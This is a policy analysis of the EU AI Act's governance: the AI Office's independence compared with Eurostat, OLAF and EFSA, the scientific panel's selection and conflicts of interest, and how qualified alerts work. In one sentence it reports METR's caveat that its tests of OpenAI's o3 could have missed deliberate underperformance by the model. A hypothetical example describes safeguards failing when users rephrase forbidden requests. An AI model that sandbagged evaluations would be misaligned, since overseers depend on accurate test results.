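Eurostat and the anti-fraud office OLAF are part of the Commission. Under EU statistics law, as amended in 2015, Eurostat's director-general alone decides on statistical methods and the content and timing of releases, and may not take instructions from any EU institution or government. OLAF's director-general has similar protection when opening and running investigations.

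| | EFSA | Eurostat | OLAF | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head? | Its management board, from a Commission shortlist | The Commission | The Commission, after consulting Parliament and the Council, for a single seven-year term | The Commission |
| Who may give instructions? | Nobody may dictate a scientific opinion | Nobody, on statistical work | Nobody, on investigations | Superiors in the Commission |
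| Who controls the budget? | Its board adopts it; Parliament and the Council set the EU's contribution | The Commission, within the EU budget | The Commission, but OLAF has its own budget line | DG CONNECT, within the EU budget |
| Who publishes? | EFSA, including minority opinions | Eurostat's director-general | OLAF, though it rarely publishes case reports | The Commission, with no general duty to publish evaluations |

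Eurostat is the most useful comparison for the AI Office because politicians care a lot about its numbers. EU countries are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP, and the Commission and the Council can begin proceedings against those that don't. In April 2016 Eurostat put the previous year's deficit at 5.1% for Spain and 4.4% for Portugal. That summer the Commission proposed cancelling the fines that both countries faced, and the Council agreed. The decision was political and many people criticised it, but it didn't require anyone to change the deficit figures, and critics could quote those figures against it. A protected AI Office could work the same way. Its test results would be on the public record, and a Commissioner who didn't act on them would have to explain why.

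The comparison with Eurostat has limits. Detailed accounting rules define a budget deficit, so an official who understates one has to break a rule that other statisticians know. No comparable rules set how hard a tester should try to make a model produce a cyberattack. The AI Office's evaluators would therefore have far more room for judgement than Eurostat's statisticians have, and a guarantee of independence would protect their careless judgements as well as their careful ones.

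OLAF's position is even more awkward than the AI Office's, because it is part of the Commission and also investigates fraud there. Its director-general can take the Commission to court over a measure that threatens OLAF's independence. Giovanni Kessler did so in 2016, after the Commission lifted his immunity in a Belgian criminal investigation. The Commission can still put pressure on OLAF, but OLAF's head has a public way to resist, and the head of the AI Office has no equivalent right. OLAF's practice of keeping case reports confidential would be a poor model, though, because public scrutiny of test results is one of the main benefits that independence should bring.

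### The case for an agency

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) make the fullest academic case for a separate agency in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*. They argue that an agency with its own legal identity, like EFSA, would have a defined mission and more freedom from the Commission's political agenda. It could also issue binding decisions, which parties could appeal. At present, outsiders can't easily see what the Office contributed to a Commission decision. But elsewhere in the article, Novelli and colleagues favour a hybrid, in which a Commission department shares the work with one or more agencies.

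Some businesses also wanted an agency. DIGITAL SME's *The case for an EU AI Agency* welcomed Parliament's plan on behalf of small technology companies. Sixty companies and business associations had signed DIGITAL SME's open letter calling for a body that would do more than monitor compliance. DIGITAL SME's members may have wanted different things from such a body than people worried about dangerous models did.

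Bruegel also models trade threats as a simple game. Suppose the EU gains 2 from enforcing a rule against an American company and loses 5 from a trade war. If the EU doubts that the US would impose tariffs, which would also hurt Americans, it enforces the rule and gains 2. If retaliation is certain, enforcing the rule leaves the EU 3 worse off than backing down, so the Commission backs down. An authority concerned only with proper enforcement would ignore the 5 and enforce the rule either way, so there would be less reason to threaten it.

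The game leaves out some of Washington's possible responses, such as imposing the tariffs anyway, or pressing the Parliament and the member states to change the law or cut the agency's budget. The argument is also about decisions, and applies to findings only indirectly. A separate agency wouldn't expect to back down, so it would have less reason to avoid an alarming test result.

Some evidence suggests that independence improves enforcement. Bruegel cites a 2018 study by Koop and Hanretty of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, which found that those with more formal independence had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Reputation is an imperfect measure, since observers may rate an authority highly partly because they know it is independent. Other research that Bruegel cites found that independence had no effect when it existed only on paper and the government kept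 some control. A law that moved the AI Office to another building but let the Commission choose its director and set its budget could easily create only this kind of independence.

### The case against

Setting up an agency takes years. In May 2023 Tudorache told Agence Europe that the one to two years before the AI Act took full effect would also be used to prepare the AI Office. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority's timeline suggests that this would have been fast for a full agency. The Commission proposed the authority in July 2021, lawmakers adopted the regulation in 2024, and it will start supervising financial groups directly in 2028. At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in January 2027 would be ready in mid-2033. Until then, the existing Office would have to supervise several generations of models, and its best staff might not want to wait to find out whether the new agency would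 be in a city where they wanted to live.

A new agency might also have less influence over the largest companies. Google or OpenAI can hire more lawyers than the AI Office has staff, but the Commission has decades of experience defending large competition fines in court. An agency would have to gain that experience while its first opponents tested the limits of its powers. An agency can survive a legal challenge, as ESMA did, but the outcome in that case was uncertain for more than a year.

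Separation from the Commission doesn't protect an agency from industry either. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors found that none of the four EU agencies it examined, including EFSA and the medicines agency, handled conflicts of interest adequately. EFSA also relied heavily on companies' own studies when it assessed the weedkiller glyphosate, and refused to release some of them until the EU's General Court overturned its refusals in 2019. Lawmakers responded that year with stricter transparency rules. An AI agency could be easier to capture than the present Office if AI companies were almost the only outsiders who took an interest in it.

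As evidence of the danger of interference, the think tank Bruegel cites a study by Lambert, which found that US banking regulators were 44.7% less likely to open enforcement actions against banks that lobbied them. But the main US banking regulators already have considerable independence from the government, so the study is at least as good a reason to worry about lobbying of a new AI agency.

Novelli and colleagues also warn that an agency could become isolated from the rest of the EU's institutions, or limit its workload by claiming that only "pure AI" falls within its remit. Its actions could drift from the Commission's strategy too. They think it unlikely to drift far, because research on existing agencies shows that these agencies mostly deal with the Commission department closest to their work. That may disappoint people who want an agency so that it can ignore DG CONNECT.

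The agency that Parliament designed would also have brought in a new kind of political pressure, because its voting board members would all have come from national authorities. The French authority might find it hard to be neutral about Mistral, and others might want to protect their own national companies. Parliament's text required those authorities to refuse outside instructions, but the Commission has long experience of resisting national governments, and a board of 27 national representatives might be worse at it.

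Bruegel supports a separate authority for the DSA but considers one "currently unsuitable" for the AI Act, where it thinks a move is unlikely to be both beneficial and feasible for now. If the EU followed this advice, the DSA team would leave DG CONNECT and the AI Office would stay, losing part of the cooperation that Viola gave as the reason for putting it there.

### What would take a move, and what would take a clause

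A few sentences added to Article 64 of the AI Act could give findings the protection that matters most. Lawmakers could copy Eurostat's rule and make the head of the AI Safety unit solely responsible for the content and timing of evaluation reports. A director could then add a comment or ask for more tests, but could not rewrite the conclusion or hold the report back. Trade secrets would need protection, and some details of dangerous capabilities should stay secret, but a short public summary with the main result would still be possible in most cases.

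Further clauses could come from OLAF's rules, such as a single fixed term for the head and the right to sue the Commission. A head who can't be reappointed has less reason to please whoever makes the appointment. The AI Office could also have an outside advisory board like Eurostat's, which reports on Eurostat to Parliament and the Council every year. None of this would conflict with Meroni, because the Commission would keep its powers. The Commission could introduce much of it sooner by amending its own 2024 decision, but it could also reverse those changes the same way.

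Solving some problems would require a different department, but not an agency. The Office's director is responsible for both promoting and policing AI, and a clause on instructions would not change that. The Commission could move the safety and regulation units to a department with no promotional role, as it did with the food committees in 1997. The four units that mostly fund or promote AI could stay where they are. The safety staff would lose some daily contact with the DSA team, but the two groups could still share files.

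Moving the AI Office out of the Commission would improve transparency less than Novelli and colleagues seem to hope, and less than a duty to publish evaluations would. They worry that the Commission can use the EU's rules on access to documents to withhold papers that affect a company's commercial interests. But Parliament's independent Office would have been subject to the same rules, and they also mention transparency problems at Frontex, the EU's border agency, which is already separate from the Commission.

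Neither moving the Office nor adding a clause on its independence would give it evidence of its own. In November 2026 the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisers called, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, for more capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. Without that capacity, even an agency free to publish whatever it liked would have little information that didn't come from the providers.

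An agency would add the most independence in careers and enforcement decisions. Even with Eurostat's protections, an evaluator in the Commission who wants a senior post will eventually need the approval of people who may hold an inconvenient report against them. In an agency, its own management would decide promotions. An agency with power over fines and market bans could also enforce the rules when the College of Commissioners had reasons not to, but that would give unelected experts some of the choices that are hardest to delegate under the Meroni doctrine.

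## Who chooses the panel's experts and controls their work?

The Commission chooses the members of the scientific panel, assigns much of their work and can dismiss them. But the members have careers elsewhere, so they don't need promotions from the Commission, which they may have to contradict. Nobody may tell them what to conclude, and they can start preparing an alert without permission. Their ties to AI companies are a harder problem, because the rules bar members from working for a provider but not from working for an organisation that tests models under an agreement with a provider.

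### How the Commission chose 60 experts

Article 68 of the AI Act left the details of the panel to the Commission, which set them out in Implementing Regulation 2025/454. The Commission invites applications and decides how many members to appoint for each term. It can appoint up to 60, and chose that number for the first term. It must consult the AI Board about the number of members, but does not have to consult it about whom to appoint.

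AI Office staff analysed the applications and checked public information, such as publications, for possible conflicts of interest, according to the privacy statement in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The Office therefore helped choose the experts whose warnings it will receive. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, which ranged from testing models to measuring the computing power used to train them.

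The Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. These nationals must hold at least four-fifths of the panel's seats, or 48 out of 60. The Commission may depart from the per-country limits if nobody suitable applies, or if keeping to them would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, traced the quotas to pressure from national governments, which had to approve the regulation. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models, and urged the Commission to use the exception. Computer scientists on the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee had also objected to the upper limit, arguing in *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for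 Evidence Survey* (2024) that some rare expertise might exist only in certain regions. The Future of Life Institute was happier with the quotas, reasoning in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that about half the seats would still be free for scarce specialists.

All 27 member states got at least one seat. On the European Commission's list, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each. Forty-nine members are nationals of EU countries, Iceland or Norway, and none are from Liechtenstein. The other 11, one fewer than the maximum allowed from elsewhere, include Canadians, Americans and Britons.

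The quotas make it a little harder for the Commission to fill the panel with like-minded people. They may also let governments influence the selection, because applicants could attach a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise. Zenner advised the Commission not to "blindly trust" governments' recommendations. Members serve in a personal capacity, though, and do not represent their countries.

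### The members and their employers

Most members work at universities. Others work for research organisations, civil-society groups or bodies linked to the public sector. The best known is probably Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Under the regulation, the panel recommends its chair and vice-chair by a simple majority, and the Commission then appoints them. The regulation doesn't specify whether the Commission may reject a recommendation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was using both men's titles by November 2026, so the Commission seems to have accepted the panel's recommendation.

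Nationality is a poor guide to where members work. The University of Cambridge lists two more members at Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, who fill an Italian and a Spanish place on the panel. Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto used to belong to the centre. Mantas Mazeika, one of two Lithuanians, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers. The regulation has no quota for employers or networks, although shared colleagues and funders probably influence an expert's views at least as much as nationality does.

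A company facing an alert might complain that the Commission picked people inclined to see danger. CAIS, for example, organised a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Bengio signed it. The complaint would have some merit, since people can be biased by their own past warnings. But the panel exists to look for systemic risks, and most people who study those risks do so because they worry about them. The panel also has members with other interests, such as the law professor Michèle Finck and the roboticist Raja Chatila.

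### Renewal and dismissal

The Commission can renew members' two-year terms any number of times, although the chair and vice-chair can serve only two terms in those posts. The regulation gives no criteria for renewal, so in mid-2028 the Commission could drop its sharpest critics without giving a reason. A single longer term, like that of the head of the EU's anti-fraud office, would remove the pressure to please the Commission in order to be renewed. Panel members still have less to lose than Commission officials, since a professor who loses a seat keeps a salary and a laboratory, while an official who annoys a director-general may face the consequences for 20 years.

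Dismissal during a term is harder to justify. The Commission may dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, and Article 10(5) lets the AI Office itself dismiss members for breaking the independence rules. Neither provision allows dismissal for an unwelcome opinion. However, the 2025 call for applications added a vaguer ground: the Commission may dismiss members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the panel's deliberations. This ground isn't in the regulation, so a member dismissed on it would have a decent argument in court.

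The regulation names no outside body to hear the member's side. The Commission also picks the replacement, normally from a reserve list of qualified applicants. The Future of Life Institute wanted a new call for applications each time, mainly because a reserve list would go out of date.

### Tasks, procedures and pay

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the panel's Secretariat. The Joint Research Centre isn't part of DG CONNECT, the department that promotes AI, so its role may give the panel some distance from that department. But the Centre and DG CONNECT both answer to the Commission.

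The Secretariat drafts the panel's rules of procedure, which cover conflicts of interest and voting. They include votes by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. The panel adopts the rules by a simple majority, but only with the Secretariat's agreement, so the experts can't change their working methods if the Secretariat objects.

The Commission also decides which experts work on each task. After consulting the chair, it may appoint a rapporteur to lead a task and two contributors to help. Members can express interest in a task but can't insist on being chosen. The Commission considers their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and "other factors relevant for the efficient performance of the task". These criteria are sensible, but broad enough to let the Commission pass over an expert it finds awkward without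 giving a reason.

Suppose the AI Office wants advice on whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Ten panel members know the subject well, and four of them have published papers showing that similar safeguards fail. The Commission would be within its powers to choose its rapporteur from the other six. The resulting report might be completely honest and still be more reassuring than the one the whole panel would have written.

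The AI Office has a large say in which questions the panel works on, too. At a meeting in November 2026, it told members which of its priorities needed scientific input, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also invited them to suggest their own topics for discussion with the Office.

The Office also has influence through pay, because panel members earn fees only for tasks it requests. A member who prepares an alert about a model on their own initiative receives only expenses, however long the work takes. The Commission can also appoint members to test models on its behalf. It must then check whether this work would compromise their current panel tasks, but the Office is still a possible source of further work for experts who may need to criticise it.

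The Commission may have adopted the pay rule for budgetary reasons, because a public body can't easily promise to fund any work that 60 experts choose to begin. But unpaid work favours members whose employers give them time for it. If those employers have agreements with AI companies, the rule could make the panel more dependent on people with industry ties. A small fixed budget controlled by the chair would avoid both the open-ended funding commitment and the reliance on unpaid work.

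The Secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations, but can withhold them to protect trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union", a term the regulation doesn't define. The Commission could try to use this last ground to withhold an opinion that might cause trouble during trade talks. Experts who responded by releasing confidential material themselves could lose their seats.

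### What protects the members

Article 7(2) is the most important safeguard against the Commission using its control over tasks to influence the panel's findings. It allows members to prepare alerts "at any time" on their own initiative. The AI Office can choose its own questions and rapporteurs, but it can't stop a group of members from investigating a model that the Office would rather leave alone. Members acting on their own initiative do have less access to information, since only a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat can ask the AI Office to obtain a provider's documents.

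Article 68, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, bans panel members from taking instructions, including from their employers. The Commission can still ask an expert to answer a question, as long as it doesn't tell the expert what the answer should be. If an official asked a rapporteur to call a risk "moderate" instead of "high", the rapporteur would have a legal reason to refuse.

Members can also seek evidence in public. If at least three of them ask for a hearing with companies, researchers or other outsiders, the chair may request one from the Secretariat but doesn't have to. If a hearing takes place, the Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. The Future of Life Institute had also asked for the agenda and minutes to be published within two weeks, but the final regulation doesn't require either document.

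Members' public declarations of interest let outsiders check the Commission's judgement. The form covers jobs, advisory roles, research support, investments, patents and public positions, as well as the interests of close family members. The Commission promises "technical measures" to keep the completed forms out of search results. This helps protect relatives, who did not apply to join the panel, but a journalist who searches for a member's name may not find the declaration.

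### What Article 10(2) covers

Article 10(2) defines independence from providers quite narrowly. During their term, members may not be employees of a provider, or have a contract with one, where this could affect their independence. The call for applications extended the ban back to the date a candidate applied, but it doesn't cover earlier jobs. Miles Brundage, for example, led policy research at OpenAI until 2024 and could join the panel less than two years later. The regulation also doesn't stop members from taking a job at an AI company as soon as they leave the panel.

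The condition about affecting independence is sensible because anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with a provider, and a ban on all contracts would disqualify most of the people who study these models. But someone has to decide which contracts affect independence, and the regulation makes the Secretariat responsible for managing conflicts of interest.

An earlier draft of the regulation had stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes a clause under which experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider. The final regulation has no such clause, and members must instead declare many of the interests that the draft would have banned. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported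 significant changes on conflicts of interest when the Commission adopted the regulation.

| Situation | Does Article 10(2) bar it? | Does the declaration form ask about it? |
|---|---|---|
| A member works for Google | Yes | Yes |
| A member advises Mistral for a fee | Yes, if the contract could affect independence | Yes |
| A member left OpenAI a year before applying | No | Yes, going back five years |
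| A member owns €20,000 of shares in an AI company | Apparently not | Yes, above €10,000 |
| An AI company funds a member's research institute | Not on its wording | Yes, going back five years |
| A member's employer tests OpenAI's models under an agreement | Not on its wording | Partly, through questions about employers and research support |
| A member's husband or wife works for an AI company | No | Yes, if this could seem to undermine independence |
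| A member helped to write the Code of Practice | No | Probably, under public positions |

A "yes" on the form doesn't by itself disqualify a candidate. If Commission officials find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint the person, or appoint them with restrictions, such as a ban on drafting certain opinions or voting on certain items. ICCL wanted any declared conflict to make a candidate ineligible. The Commission's approach is more flexible, but it lets the AI Office help decide which experts must stay out of a vote on a warning addressed to the AI Office.

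### Evaluators and authors of the Code

In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, among its "embedded assessors". Both have links to the panel. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and Charlotte Stix has led its work on AI governance. Hjalmar Wijk has worked as a researcher at METR. OpenAI's agreements are with the organisations, so working for either one doesn't make a person OpenAI's employee or contractor, and Article 10(2) as worded doesn't apply.

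The ties could still matter. An evaluator needs access to unreleased models, and the company that grants access can usually end it. METR's policy has been to refuse payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accept free access and computing credits, so a test based only on money would miss much of the relationship. A member in this position might hesitate to support a harsh alert about OpenAI. Bias could also help OpenAI indirectly if the member helped to write an alert about one of its competitors.

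In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute criticises a similar gap in draft rules for the experts the Commission hires to test models. Uuk argues that a focus on formal contracts misses research funding, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards. The same objection applies to Article 10(2). The European Medicines Agency goes further, with a three-year restriction that covers even unpaid strategic advice to drug companies.

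But dependence on a company for access doesn't always keep an evaluator quiet. Uuk also quotes METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's o3 model, where METR complained of "limited access" to information it needed to interpret its results. METR added that its tests could have missed deliberate underperformance by the model. This report is better evidence about METR than the existence of an agreement, though one frank report doesn't settle the question, particularly for a closer relationship that began later.

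The AI Office has been working on a tougher standard for evaluators. In October 2026 it published a report on a workshop about the outside evaluators that help providers assess their most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, these evaluators should be free of a provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence", and the Office plans to score them on their independence. As the rules stand, an organisation could score badly and still have an employee on the panel.

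The second possible conflict concerns the Code of Practice. Bengio and Matthias Samwald each chaired one of the groups that drafted it, and Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard were vice-chairs. Article 10(2) does not cover this work because they did it for the Commission and not for a provider. But if a company follows the Code's safety measures fully and its model still turns out to be dangerous, the panel might have to conclude that the measures were inadequate, which would be uncomfortable for the members who helped draft them.

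This conflict seems the milder of the two. Experts who wrote a safety code have a reputation at stake but no access to lose, and they may be the first to notice when a company only pretends to comply. The Commission could let them assess individual models but have other members judge whether the Code itself works.

### Would a stricter rule leave enough experts?

Zenner thinks an effective panel "necessarily requires" independent evaluators with experience of testing advanced models outside the leading companies. He believes many of the best researchers have had research grants or testing contracts from industry. He would accept such researchers on the panel as long as enough other members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

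ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) takes the opposite view. In it, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argue that AI companies have spent years buying influence in universities and think tanks, so officials can't manage conflicts of interest and must eliminate them. They also warn that an AI company could attack a decision based on the panel's work by challenging the experts' impartiality. D&A Pharma, a drug company, made that argument about experts who advised on its medicine, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour in March 2024. Shrishak and Ryan expect the Commission to find enough excellent academics without conflicts, and would send those with conflicts to the Advisory Forum.

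The Commission could probably fill 60 seats this way, since hundreds of people applied, but replacing the skills would be much harder. Few academics have tested an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, because companies give very few outsiders that access. A panel without such people might be impartial and still fail to notice that a company had run the wrong test.

Uuk proposes a compromise that would bar the Commission's own evaluators from having current ties to any provider of general-purpose models but disregard past ties until August 2028, because the field is still so small. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify a candidate. However, a ban on current ties would deprive the panel of experts it needs if it covered everyone whose employer has an agreement with an AI company.

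A narrower rule would lose less. An alert needs a majority of the 60-member panel, so three members can't carry one, but a single rapporteur can do a lot to shape its text. Members whose employers have an agreement with a company could therefore stay on the panel but take no part in drafting or voting on cases about that company or its direct competitors. They could still explain to their colleagues how the tests work. The Commission can already impose such restrictions case by case, and the panel could write them into its rules of procedure if the Secretariat agreed. Publishing the restrictions would also help. The Commission must publish members' declarations but not the restrictions that follow from them, so an outsider could learn that a member's employer works with OpenAI without finding out whether that member had helped to assess OpenAI's models.

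## How does a qualified alert work, from first suspicion to closure?

A qualified alert obliges the AI Office to examine a warning, but not to act on it. At least 31 of the panel's 60 members must vote for the alert. The Office then has two weeks to launch a measure or close the alert, and it can restart those two weeks by asking for more information. No rule on alerts expressly requires the Office to explain a closure, and it is unclear whether the public would learn that an alert had existed.

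### The two grounds

In the European Commission's text, Article 90 lists two grounds for a qualified alert. One is a suspected concrete risk at EU level, and the other is a suspicion that a model meets the Article 51 conditions for being classified as having systemic risk.

An alert on the first ground has to name a concrete danger, such as a model helping criminals break into hospital networks. A general worry that models are improving too fast would probably not be concrete enough. The harm need not have happened yet, and the model doesn't have to be in the systemic-risk class.

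The second ground for an alert is that a model may belong in the systemic-risk class. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* explains that alerts should make the AI Office aware of such models, in addition to the Office's own monitoring. For example, a provider may have failed to notify the Commission, or a model may be unusually capable for its size.

According to activemind.legal's *Article 51*, a model belongs to the class if benchmarks and other suitable tools show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve, while the computing threshold of 10^25 operations changes only when the Commission changes it.

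The alert can be short. It must give a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant. The panel doesn't have to prove its suspicion, recommend a measure or hear the provider's side first.

### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a company releases a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The company trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters. The total is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, or 90% of the threshold.

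The law therefore doesn't presume that this model has high-impact capabilities, and the panel would need a case based on what the model can do. However, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data also count towards the total, so another 10^24 operations of such work would bring the model up to the threshold. Outsiders can often estimate from published figures how much computing the main training run used, but they rarely know how much came afterwards.

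Three panel members test the model's public version on 50 simulated company networks. It breaks into 24, while the best model already in the systemic-risk class breaks into 23. A difference of one network is too small to be meaningful in a test of this size, but the members only need to show that the two models are roughly equal. They also find that the public version's safeguards fail when a user rephrases a forbidden request.

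The Commission would judge such a case using the criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the amount of data and computing, the types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users. A model can therefore enter the class with less than 10^25 operations if the other evidence is strong enough.

The three members would be wise to cite both grounds, so that the company's lawyers can't use a mismatch between two articles. Article 51 allows the Commission to classify a model after any qualified alert, but the European Commission's *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. The mismatch shouldn't matter much because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

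### Asking for the provider's documents

The three members might also want to see the company's own test results. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents from a provider at the panel's request if access to them is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. It cites Article 68(2) for those tasks, but in the text on ai-act-law.eu, that paragraph sets the conditions for membership and Article 68(3) lists the tasks. The panel's own rules cite the right paragraph, and a court would probably treat the error as a drafting mistake.

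Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454, only a rapporteur can make the request, and at least a third of the panel, or 20 of 60 members, must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the panel from doing the task, and that the request goes no further than the task requires.

The wording of the first condition makes it easy for a reluctant official at the Office to refuse the members' request. An alert needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so if the members' evidence is already good, the official could reply that they can write the alert without the documents. If the evidence is weak, the official could call the request too speculative. A sensible official would accept that some documents can turn a vague suspicion into a specific one.

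The Office has two weeks to process a complete request. It must give reasons if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, and it must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions. Even when it agrees that a request is justified, it "may" prepare a demand to the provider but doesn't have to.

If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the two contributors can read them, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and explain how the group will keep them safe. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk. If it grants access, the other 57 members would still have to vote on an alert without reading some of its most important evidence, and trust three colleagues whom the Commission had chosen for the task.

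An alert that members start on their own initiative may also lack a rapporteur. The Commission "may" appoint one for each of the panel's tasks, including alerts, but it doesn't have to. Without one, the three members in the example would have nobody with the right to ask for documents, even if all 57 colleagues supported them. The panel's rules of procedure probably can't solve this, because they can't override the regulation.

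Members may not be able to fill the gap with knowledge from their other work either. An evaluator who has tested an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement might know which document to ask for but be unable to tell the panel why. A hearing could also produce evidence, but the published list of participants and conclusions could reveal the panel's suspicion before it votes.

The simplest solution would often be to send the alert first and let the Office collect the documents. The low standard of proof suggests that lawmakers intended this order.

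### Thirty-one votes

An alert needs the support of a majority of all panel members, not just of those who vote. If 15 members of a full panel of 60 abstain or don't reply, and the other 45 vote 30 to 15 in favour, the alert fails by one vote.

Members who stay out of a vote because of a conflict of interest also count toward the total used to calculate the majority, because the rule makes no exception for them. If ten members had ties to the company or its competitors, the drafters would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. Stricter rules on conflicts would therefore make alerts harder to adopt. It would be better to leave members with conflicts out of the total, but the Commission would have to amend the regulation.

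The majority requirement has a reasonable purpose. According to the regulation's preamble, it reflects the possible consequences of an alert for a provider. Without it, a handful of members could use the authority of 60 experts to support a personal theory. But few members are likely to be specialists in any one danger, so most will have to rely on colleagues' judgement. Some may prefer to abstain when they feel unqualified, which has the same effect as voting against the alert.

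A silence procedure, which treats a missing reply as consent, could reverse that effect by counting the 15 members who didn't reply as supporters of the alert. It is unclear whether the panel's rules of procedure allow this for alerts. The Secretariat has to publish those rules, but the European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't mention any. A company could also easily attack an alert adopted by silence by arguing that 31 experts had never decided anything.

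After a successful vote, the panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface that the AI Office provides. It can later correct, change or withdraw the alert there. The regulation requires a majority to issue an alert but sets no voting rule for withdrawing one. The rules of procedure should require 31 votes for withdrawal too. Otherwise, a few members could give in to pressure and withdraw an alert that most of the panel still supported.

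### The Office's two weeks

The two weeks begin when the Office receives a complete alert. If the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it.

Suppose the panel sends its alert about the 100-billion-parameter model on 1 February 2027. The Office should decide by 15 February, but on 12 February it asks for the logs of the network tests. The panel sends them on 26 February, which moves the deadline to 12 March. On 11 March the Office asks how the testers chose the 50 networks. The panel answers on 25 March, which moves the deadline to 8 April, more than nine weeks after the alert arrived.

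Both questions are reasonable, and a rushed review might have led the Office to close the alert too soon. But the regulation sets no limit on the number of questions and no consequence for missing the deadline. Allowing only one restart would give the Office enough time to check the evidence and make it harder to put off an awkward decision.

The regulation also lets the Office question "the requesting member", although an alert comes from the whole panel and has no requesting member. The drafters probably copied the phrase from the rules on document requests, where it also appears. The wording makes it unclear whether the three members who ran the tests can answer alone or need another vote, which would take more time.

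If the Office does act, it could meet the deadline just by sending the company a list of questions, because a request for information counts as a measure. No rule sets a date for finishing the investigation.

It is less clear whether talks alone would count as a measure. The Commission prefers to start with talks, and Articles 91 to 93 let the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" before it makes a formal request. If opening such a dialogue counts, the Office could keep the alert open while it talks to the company. If not, it would have to either send a formal request within the two weeks or close the alert and continue the talks without it.

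The Office must inform the AI Board before launching a measure. The Secretariat then consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measure. The panel therefore stays involved after the alert only if the Office decides to act.

### What the Commission can do next

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
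| 52 | Place a model in the systemic-risk class | The model meets the criteria in Annex XIII |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance, or the panel needs them for its tasks |
| 92 | Test the model or appoint experts to do so | Documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or a model in the class may pose a systemic risk |
| 93(1)(a) | Require compliance with the basic duties of all providers | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
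| 93(1)(b) | Require the provider to reduce a risk | The step is "necessary and appropriate", and an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk |
| 93(1)(c) | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |

In the example, the Commission would probably start by requesting documents and then designate the model as one with systemic risk. The company would have to take on the extra duties for such models, and the model would go on a public list. The company could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gave detailed reasons that had arisen since the decision.

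Designation matters because the European Commission's *Article 92* provides for evaluations of systemic risk only for models with systemic risk. A provider could argue that the Office has no right to test an unclassified model to find out whether it belongs in that class. The Office could answer that a model with high-impact capabilities belongs there whether or not it is listed. The Office could also test the model for compliance with the basic duties if the documents weren't enough, but that would be an awkward basis for testing hacking ability.

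When the Office tests a model, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the model's weights (its trained parameters), use of the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers were trying. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

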